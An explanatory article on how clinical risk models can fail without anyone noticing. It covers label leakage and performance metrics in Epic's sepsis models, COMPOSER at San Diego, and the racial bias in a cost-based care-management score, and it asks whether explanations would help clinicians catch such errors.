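# Clinical risk models that failed unnoticed, and whether explanations would help clinicians catch the errors

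## How a risk score reaches the clinician, and what can be hidden

A clinical risk model is software that turns a patient's data into a score for how likely they are to have an illness, experience an event or need care. Hospitals use these models to warn of sepsis (organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection), predict kidney injury, detect pneumonia and choose which patients should get extra care. Some models are short formulas that add up a few weighted measurements. Others are neural networks, whose many internal numbers are set by training on past records.

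Several of these models worked less well at a new hospital, or for one group of patients, than their developers' figures had suggested, and the clinicians who read the scores had no way to tell. One popular remedy is to attach an explanation to each score. Others are to use only models simple enough for people to follow, or to publish where and for which patients a model has worked. Which of these would have helped depends on where the fault lay, so this section follows one score from start to finish.

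### From the record to the screen

In December 2022 the University of California San Diego switched on COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis, in two emergency departments. According to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024), the hospital's computers send a message whenever a patient arrives, moves or leaves, which gives the software a current list of patients. Every hour the software fetches each patient's laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and medicines from the electronic record. The network uses these to score the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours. If the data differ too much from the training data, the software marks the case "indeterminate".

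The software then compares the score with the alert threshold and notifies staff if the score reaches it. The San Diego team set the threshold so that the model would catch 80% of patients with sepsis. Earlier work had found that 20.1% of alerts at this setting were correct. The software writes the score and the main factors behind it into the patient's record. When a nurse next opens the chart of a patient whose score has reached the threshold, a warning appears and lists those factors. The nurse can answer that there is no sign of infection, that treatment or tests are under way, or that a doctor will be told immediately. Any of these answers silences the alert for 8 or 12 hours.

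Nurses saw about 235 COMPOSER alerts a month across the two departments and said they would call the doctor for more than half of them. After the launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% the team had projected statistically, so COMPOSER does not count as a failure. But the study compared two periods without randomising anyone, and the difference was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

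Before the nurse opens the chart, other people have already chosen the model's inputs, the alert threshold and the definition of sepsis. A patient who scores just below the threshold sets off no alert, so a missed case looks the same to the nurse as a healthy patient.

The definition of sepsis supplies the label, which is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict. No single test establishes who has sepsis, and *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of one "gold standard" definition among the field's basic problems. Boussina and colleagues counted patients as septic if staff had drawn a blood culture and given at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, and if a standard measure of organ failure had risen by two points or more around the same time. Because this definition depends partly on what clinicians did,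 a patient with sepsis whom nobody suspected or treated would count as a patient without it. Performance figures measure how well scores match the labels, which can differ from what clinicians care about.

### What the performance figures measure

Developers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) first. It is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so it depends only on the order of the scores. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted risk matches how often the condition occurs among patients given that prediction. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a risk of 20%, about 20 of them will have the condition.

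A model can rank patients well by risk and still give them inaccurate probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers trained it on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. In 894 women recruited from 2015 to 2019, it reached an AUROC of 0.91, which is high, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues add that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though a woman at extreme risk of cancer would then seem not to need advanced surgery.

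The test on the 894 women was an external validation, which uses patients from a hospital or population that did not supply the model's training data. (Van Calster and colleagues also count tests on patients from a later period at the same place.) An internal validation tests the model on patients held back from the original population. It can show that the model has learned more than the quirks of individual records, but not how it will do somewhere else.

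AUROC and calibration do not directly measure what a threshold will do on a ward, so one has to count patients. In a ward of 1,000 patients, for example, 70 might have the illness that a model is meant to find.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 56 | 186 | 242 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 744 | 758 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags (56 of 70, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag (744 of 930, also 80%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition (56 of 242, or 23%). A nurse looking at an alert needs the PPV, because applying sensitivity or specificity requires knowing whether the patient has the condition, and the nurse does not know that yet.

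Suppose the same software is used on a ward where only 35 of the 1,000 patients are ill, and its sensitivity and specificity both stay at 80%.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 28 | 193 | 221 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 772 | 779 |
| Total | 35 | 965 | 1,000 |

The PPV is now 28 of 221, or 13%. On the first ward nearly one alert in four was right; on the second it is about one in eight. Nobody has changed the model. There are fewer ill patients to find and slightly more healthy ones to flag by mistake. In symbols, with *p* for the share of patients who are ill:

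PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Overall accuracy does not reveal the change, because the model classifies 800 of 1,000 patients correctly on each ward. A model that never flagged anyone would be useless but more accurate, with 930 patients classified correctly on the first ward and 965 on the second.

Sensitivity and specificity can change with the patients being tested, although the example treats them as constant. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* does the same for practical purposes, as do many textbook calculations. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* works through a case in which the threshold stays fixed while the patients' measurements shift towards the healthy end. Sensitivity falls and specificity rises, with variation of about 30%. A hospital that knows its own rate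 of illness can estimate its PPV from sensitivity and specificity measured elsewhere, but it would be unwise to rely on the estimate without checking it.

When a model scores patients repeatedly during a stay, its measured performance also depends on whether researchers judge it once per patient, by the highest score before the illness began, or judge every score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both for one commercial model over 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5% per patient, compared with 0.62 and 4% per prediction. Both pairs are correct, but someone who reads only the first would expect far fewer false alarms than the second implies.

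Choosing the threshold is as much a medical judgement as a statistical one. For ADNEX, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed. Van Calster and colleagues want thresholds to be chosen by weighing harms in this way, and they see no sound basis for simply requiring a sensitivity of, say, 90%. San Diego's 80% target seems open to the same objection, because it limits the number of missed patients without limiting the number of false alarms.

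Moving from the first ward to the second is a mild case of distribution shift, a difference in patients, equipment or practice between the training data and the place of use. Shift can also develop over time at a single hospital. To detect it, the San Diego team checks whether the typical value of each input stays within the range of the training data, and recalculates sensitivity and PPV every two weeks. This monitoring takes staff and money, and clinicians can't tell from the score on the screen whether anyone is doing it.

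### Three things that can be hidden

People often call a model a "black box" without saying what is hidden or who hid it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term for either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that a company keeps secret. An opaque model is one whose users cannot see how it reaches its scores because it is secret, too complex to follow, or both.

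Secrecy and complexity are separate properties of a model. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the records company Epic Systems sold to hundreds of hospitals, was secret but simple. It was a logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum. Anyone can inspect a neural network whose developers publish every internal number, but nobody can follow its calculations. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, point out that a diagnostic model may contain millions of such numbers, far more than a doctor can hold in mind. Rudin notes that outsiders at least know which variables go into a complex but public model, whereas they may not even be able to submit test cases to a secret one. She adds that a very simple secret formula is easy to reconstruct from its outputs, which gives a company that wants to protect its product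 a perverse incentive to make it more complicated than necessary.

The track record can also be missing, largely independently of the other two. A hospital may know a model's exact formula and still not know how it performs on local patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) states that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients. By Epic's count, the second version of its model was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025, before anyone had reported an external validation across several health systems.

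Each gap needs a different fix. Publishing the formula ends the secrecy, but a complex model stays as hard to follow as before. Simplifying the model makes its reasoning understandable if the owner discloses it. A hospital can test the model locally without either fix, because every measure in the ward example needs only the scores and the patients' outcomes. Local testing can therefore show that a secret, incomprehensible model is failing, but finding out why will be harder.

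### Forms of explanation, and two claims about them

"Explanation" can mean several different things. A person can read the full calculation of an interpretable model, such as a short points table, so its scores need no separate explanation. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method that explains a prediction after the model has made it. For data from patient records, the usual kind is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the score and is most commonly done with SHAP. For images, the usual kind is a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the prediction.

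Some systems show similar past cases with recorded outcomes, so that the clinician can compare them with the current patient. Others supply a written rationale, which gives reasons for the advice in a few sentences of ordinary language. Model facts are published information about a model's purpose, training data, tested performance and limits, rather than about an individual score. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, propose a sheet of such facts for intensive care staff.

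Advocates make two claims for explanations, often together. The first is that clinicians who can see the reasons for good advice will accept it when they would otherwise have ignored it. Acceptance could improve, since Abgrall and colleagues cite a survey in which 71% of intensive care professionals doubted or were unsure that AI could be used reliably in their decisions. The second claim is that explanations help clinicians detect errors, because a doctor who sees that a prediction rests on something irrelevant can reject it and spare the patient the mistake.

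Explanations can increase clinicians' trust in a model's correct advice while making them less likely to reject its wrong advice. Suppose that a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is right about 80. Without explanations, clinicians follow its advice 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. They follow 56 correct recommendations and reject 6 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 62 correct decisions. If an explanation persuades clinicians without helping them tell right advice from wrong, it might raise both rates to 90%. They would then follow 72 correct recommendations and reject only 2 wrong ones, for a total of 74 correct decisions. Accuracy would rise by 12 percentage points, but clinicians would follow 18 wrong recommendations instead of 14. A study that reported only total accuracy would make the explanations look successful and hide this increase in over-reliance, which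 means following a model's advice when it is wrong (researchers also call it automation bias).

Findings conflict on whether explanations help people catch a model's errors. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Julian Senoner and co-workers in which experts with heat maps were more likely to follow accurate predictions and also more likely to overrule wrong ones. Abgrall and colleagues warn that clinicians seem less able to spot and correct major errors when they use models that stress explainability. An experiment can settle this only if it includes cases where the model is wrong and reports how clinicians handled them separately from the cases where it was right.

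## The Epic Sepsis Model at different hospitals

Epic Systems released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Researchers outside the company have tested it many times, reporting AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.94. Part of that range comes from a second version, which Epic released in 2022. Much of the rest comes from differences in how the teams defined sepsis and which of the model's scores they included.

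Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum trained with a penalty on large weights to keep it from fitting the training records too closely. Its scores run from 0 to 100. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic set the weights using pooled records from three health care organisations that it did not name. Epic advised hospitals to choose an alert threshold between 5 and 8.

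An early outside test, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), found the model moderately accurate across five hospitals and better than the early warning score those hospitals already had.

### The Michigan validation

The University of Michigan's hospital set its threshold at 6. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, went back over 38,455 stays there between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan it was 0.63, and calibration was poor as well. The published totals give these counts:

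| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and missed the other 1,709. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. A nurse could learn very little from the absence of an alert. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives a negative predictive value of 95%, which means that 95% of unflagged patients did not have sepsis, but 93% of all patients did not have it either.

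Wong, Otles and colleagues also counted 183 septic patients whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics from clinicians. An alert might have made a difference for these patients, but staff would have had to investigate about 38 flagged stays to find each one.

### Labels that followed the clinicians

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap between Epic's figures and his own to Epic's use of billing codes as labels. A patient counted as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, but billing practices differ between hospitals and between services within a hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) reports the same problem with models that learn from discharge codes, which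 put some patients in the wrong group.

Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. According to Singh, this produced a model of whether and when clinicians recognised sepsis. Hospitals may never bill for sepsis that nobody recognised, so training could lead the model to give similar patients low scores.

The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could raise the patient's score. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer the model is supposed to predict.

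A hypothetical case shows why leakage makes a model look better than it is in a retrospective test. A patient arrives at 9:00 and scores 3. At 10:00 a doctor suspects sepsis, sends blood for culture and orders antibiotics. The model uses that order as an input, and at 10:20 the score rises to 8. By 11:00 the patient's organs are working badly enough to meet the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who later looks up the highest score before 11:00 will find the 8, which is over the threshold. The researcher will record a success with 40 minutes' warning, even though the doctor acted 20 minutes before the alert.

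### Accuracy before the first order

Kamran and colleagues measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from cases like this. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis. For each stay, they found the highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. In the last row of the table, the cut-off is the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which clinicians use to judge the severity of a suspected case).

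| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model is the same in every row. The 0.87 is high, but it includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. In the last row, the PPV is about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so staff could have done about as well by picking patients at random.

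The last cut-off matters so much because in 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before that, and the median blood culture 46 minutes before. Cutting off the scores at the blood culture alone brought the AUROC down to 0.53, while cutting them off at the order for fluids left it at 0.61. A blood culture is a fairly direct sign that a doctor suspects a serious infection, so this pattern fits the leakage account.

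Some of the fall occurred because records contain less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Patients had a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues checked the effect of early prediction by building a simple logistic regression from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUROC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Leakage therefore seems to account for part of version 1's apparent accuracy, and the difficulty of early prediction seems to account for much of the rest of the fall.

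The 0.47 probably does not mean that higher scores indicated a lower risk of sepsis. Patients who developed sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours into the stay, whereas the others stayed for a median of 86 hours. Taking the highest score from each stay may therefore have given patients without sepsis many more chances to score high.

Donna Tjandra, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) that data from after a clinician has begun to suspect sepsis can make a model's performance look strong without matching what would help clinicians in practice.

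### Other hospitals, and Epic's reply

In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues examined whether Michigan might have been an unlucky site, using more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common, which have the most use for it. Unlike in the example of the two wards, where only the PPV changed, the model ranked patients less accurately at these hospitals, perhaps because they also treat more complicated patients, many of whom look ill for other reasons.

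Two public hospitals in Houston had version 1 of the model running in their emergency departments throughout 2023. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, of which 5,433 involved sepsis. The alert appeared at some point for 2,253 of those patients, but sepsis followed within six hours, the period Epic recommended for judging the model, for only 550 of them. The median warning time was zero minutes because half the alerts came after sepsis had begun.

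The study reports a six-hour sensitivity of 14.7%, but this counts 1,703 septic patients whose alerts fell outside the six hours as not having sepsis. Counting them as septic lowers the sensitivity to about 10%. The 95% specificity is not reassuring either, since Ostermayer and colleagues got almost the same specificity from a simulated alert that fired at random. They suspect that the model did badly partly because their patients, who were mostly Hispanic and Black and relatively poor, differed from the people in Epic's training data. This is plausible, but they did not report accuracy separately for each group.

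Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the Michigan findings. The company also said its customers could see the model's accuracy data, according to Fierce Healthcare. McKnight's Senior Living quotes Wong, Otles and colleagues criticizing the growth of "confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic's response doesn't fully address this criticism, because a hospital that can read such a document still has no outside check on it.

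Epic has a better case on definitions, and Singh largely granted it. He told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it starts. A model trained to match billing codes may well do so accurately. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and co-workers that used diagnostic codes to identify sepsis and measured an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, at the top of Epic's range. Singh objected that neither hospitals nor patients care about sepsis as billing codes define it.

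A weak score can also help if the right person acts on it. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran a randomised quality-improvement study in the emergency department at MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland. Patients received antibiotics sooner when the warnings went to doctors and pharmacists, and the pharmacists' involvement may partly explain this. These models also work better in emergency departments, because sepsis that begins outside hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that begins on a ward.

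Other evidence on patient care is mixed. Burgin and colleagues, whom Kamran and colleagues cite, found no improvement in time to antibiotics. Cull and colleagues reported 44% lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis after their hospital introduced the alert. But they compared the periods before and after its introduction, and Dutta and colleagues point out that a hospital looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve.

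### Version 2

Epic's second version uses gradient-boosted trees. It adds up the outputs of a long series of small decision trees, each built to correct some of the error left by the earlier ones. Nobody could follow this sum by hand. The model has 66 inputs, which Epic chose from 900 candidates.

At the same time, Epic replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires signs of a suspected infection (a culture and antibiotics) and a marked worsening of organ function. It also let each hospital retrain the model on its own past patients. By Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used version 1 and 95 used version 2.

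In February 2026, Wong, Currey and colleagues published the main outside test of the model, covering 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems that had each tuned it to their own data. They set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of the septic patients in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
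| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gave 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

This time the outside AUROCs were about as good as Epic's own, which ran from 0.83 to 0.86, or better. But a score of 20 would trigger an alert only at Michigan, not at the other three hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but an alert was more likely to be right in Oregon, where sepsis was over three times as common.

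The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was yet available, because those scores are unreliable. They then had to drop patients who became septic within that hour. At Michigan this removed 30% of septic patients. If those patients count as missed, the model gave advance warning for about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

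Leakage seems to be a much smaller problem in version 2, although its inputs still include medicines and procedures. When Wong, Currey and colleagues moved the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no fall under the Sepsis-3 definition when they stopped at blood cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate test. They conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. Their summary measure of PPV across thresholds improved with the lactate cut-off, so the restriction may have changed which patients remained in the comparison.

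### One set of scores, three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area health system, without showing clinicians the results. The software scored patients in 198,494 encounters over more than five months in 2024. The researchers then compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Septic encounters | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
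| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

(The PPVs and warning times are for thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity.)

SEP-1 combines general signs of inflammation with failing organs. The Adult Sepsis Event requires a culture, several days of antibiotics and failing organs, which makes it stricter about infection than Sepsis-3. The definitions also place the onset of sepsis at different times, and this affects which scores count as early.

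A vendor could honestly report the best AUROC by choosing SEP-1 or the best PPV by choosing Sepsis-3. SEP-1 gives the lower PPV because fewer than half as many patients meet its definition of sepsis, so more of the alerts count as false. Sepsis-3 also has the advantage that Epic trained the model on it. The Michigan result of 0.63 is not directly comparable with any figure in this table because the 2021 study used yet another mixture of criteria.

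The choice of patients matters as much. In the Boston study, 68% of patients visited an emergency department and went home. Few of them had sepsis, and many would have been easy to distinguish from gravely ill patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all patients. By location, it was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care for predictions up to eight hours ahead. A doctor in intensive care who relied on the overall figure would overestimate how well the model performs there.

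Tuttle and colleagues found a similar effect of age when they tested version 2 at three other hospitals in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.87 in patients under 34 and 0.75 in those over 69, who had by far the most sepsis.

### False alarms and silenced alerts

In their preprint, Tuttle and colleagues attribute the gap between their per-patient and per-prediction results to how the usual per-patient method picks scores. For a patient who develops sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so a false alarm two days before onset is not counted. For everyone else, it takes the highest score in the whole stay. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave quickly, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for septic patients, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm.

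The per-prediction figures have their own weakness, because they depend on how far ahead the researcher looks. In the four health systems, staff would have had to assess 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who became septic within four hours, or 21 to 35 alerts if the limit was twelve hours. Over the whole stay, the number was between 4 and 8. A team that keeps a watchlist of patients might reasonably use the whole-stay figure, while the four-hour figure is closer to the situation of a nurse who has to answer each warning as it appears.

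Hospitals usually deal with this volume by silencing repeat alerts, as San Diego did with COMPOSER. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing and found that an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause, the AUROC per prediction dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. Scores run high in the first hours of a stay, and an early false alarm can silence alerts during the hours when the patient becomes septic. Both findings can be true, and a hospital that silences alerts should probably test the model with the silencing in place.

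An algorithm's benefit also depends on how many staff are available to respond to its alerts. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) applies a mathematical model of a busy ward to Epic sepsis scores from 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. It shows that when staff cannot respond to every alert, an algorithm with a higher AUROC can do less good than one with a lower AUROC, even if the hospital sets the best threshold for each.

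### The simpler version did worse

Wong, Currey and colleagues kept version 1 running in the background at all four health systems so they could compare the two versions on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV at 60% sensitivity ranged from 7% to 14%. Version 2 was better at every site and every threshold. Here, a model built from trees, which nobody can read, outperformed a weighted sum that a person could in principle read.

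This is weaker evidence for complexity than it looks, because version 2 also had better labels, different inputs and the option of training on each hospital's own patients, and it was tested with the same definition of sepsis used in its training. None of these studies trained a logistic regression on the same labels and local data, which would be needed to show what the trees contributed. The contribution of local tuning is just as uncertain. Tuttle and colleagues used version 2 without tuning, and their per-patient AUROC of 0.86 falls in the middle of the range for the tuned versions.

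Version 1's simplicity did not protect the hospitals that used it either. Their nurses and doctors saw the score but not the formula. Someone with the formula could have noticed that antibiotics were an input and wondered whether the model was relying on what doctors had already decided. But they could not have learned from the weights that Epic took its labels from bills or dated the start of sepsis by the clinician's own order, because Epic made those choices before calculating the weights.

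## A care-management score that predicted cost instead of illness

A poor label, one of several faults in Epic's first sepsis model, was the main fault in a score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The model's label was cost, which it predicted accurately without using race as an input. But Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

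Their paper does not name the product. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* identifies it as Impact Pro, and Senator Ron Wyden (2024) named Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, as the developer.

### How patients entered the programme

Care-management programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Because nobody can observe that benefit in advance, health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most and use software to predict who those patients are. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

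Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such tool at a large academic hospital. Outsiders usually see at most a commercial model's scores, but this team also had its inputs, the outcome it was trained to predict, and the patients' later costs and health. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, who contributed 11,929 and 88,080 patient-years respectively (a patient-year is one patient's data for one calendar year).

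The software scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, which recorded age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The health system automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information from their records to their primary care doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them. Selection did not guarantee a place. By definition, 3% of scores lie above the 97th percentile, but patients enrolled in only 1.3% of patient-years.

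### Equal cost, unequal illness

The label was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. This was a reasonable first choice, since sick people generally cost more to treat and the programme existed partly to save money. It was also the industry's usual choice. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

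But spending measures the care people receive, and some people receive less than they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients. The difference was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients also had lower spending on hospital surgery and specialists, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

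Two invented patients show how this affects a score:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active chronic conditions | 3 | 5 |
| Clinic and specialist care next year | $7,000 | $4,000 |
| Emergency care next year | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Total cost next year | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost predicted by the model | $8,000 | $8,000 |

The model predicts both patients' costs exactly and gives them the same score, although B has two more chronic conditions. If A were going to see a specialist one more time, a model that predicted cost accurately would rank her above B for extra help.

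Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad reasons for the lower spending. One is poverty, which makes care harder to reach even for insured people, who may lack transport or be unable to leave a job or children. The other is the relationship between Black patients and the health system. In an Oakland trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. The study of the score does not establish how much each reason contributed.

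### Good calibration for the wrong outcome

The researchers tested calibration by race. For a score *R* and an outcome *Y*, they asked whether

average *Y* among Black patients with score *R* = average *Y* among White patients with score *R*

The answer depended on which outcome they put in place of *Y*.

| Outcome | Black patients | White patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
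| Cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The costs differ by 3% or 4%, so the score was about equally well calibrated for cost in both groups. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions. Checking the model only against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would not have revealed this difference.

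A count of diagnoses can miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor, so the team also compared health measurements. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a gap associated with a 30% difference in death rates in earlier research.

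Black patients had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.20 for White patients, but their average score was only slightly higher (the 52nd percentile against the 50th). Their health would have justified a much larger difference. A hospital looking at simple averages would have had little reason to worry, because Black patients had both higher scores and higher costs ($8,442 against $7,540). They also made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 11.9% of the sample, so the programme might even have seemed to favour them.

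To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They took a White patient above the 97th percentile and a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This is the study's best-known result, but it is easy to misread as a forecast. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which no model can predict perfectly. It also never let a sick White patient below the cut-off replace a healthier patient above it. Choosing the sickest patients of any race would probably have produced a smaller rise, and the models that the researchers retrained to predict illness did produce one.

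### The doctors' review

Optum repeated the analysis and found the same results, but it called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". According to a 2019 news report kept by the AI Incident Database, the company said the cost model was only one of many factors meant to guide patient selection, and the most important was the doctor's expertise. If doctors had been correcting the score, the patients who enrolled should have differed from those the score alone would have chosen.

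Obermeyer and colleagues compared actual enrolment with four simulated ways of filling the same number of places. The first simulation kept the real enrolment rate at each percentile of the score but picked the patients at random, to represent a review that adds no information beyond the score.

| How patients got their places | Black patients | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
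| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| By predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| By highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| By most predicted illness | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The share of Black patients was 0.9 percentage points higher among those actually enrolled than in the random draw. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference was not statistically significant in their own test (*P* = 0.83). The enrolled patients also had no more chronic conditions than those drawn at random. Selecting patients by predicted illness within the same score bands would have nearly doubled the number of chronic conditions among those chosen, so the existing data could have been used to find sicker patients whom the score did not separate from the rest.

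Besides doctors' decisions, enrolment depended on which clinic a patient attended, on continuous insurance and on not living in a nursing home. Doctors may also have considered things that a count of conditions leaves out, such as whether a patient was likely to take part. Still, the comparison gives little support to Optum's claim that doctors' judgement was a safeguard.

### Retraining on other labels

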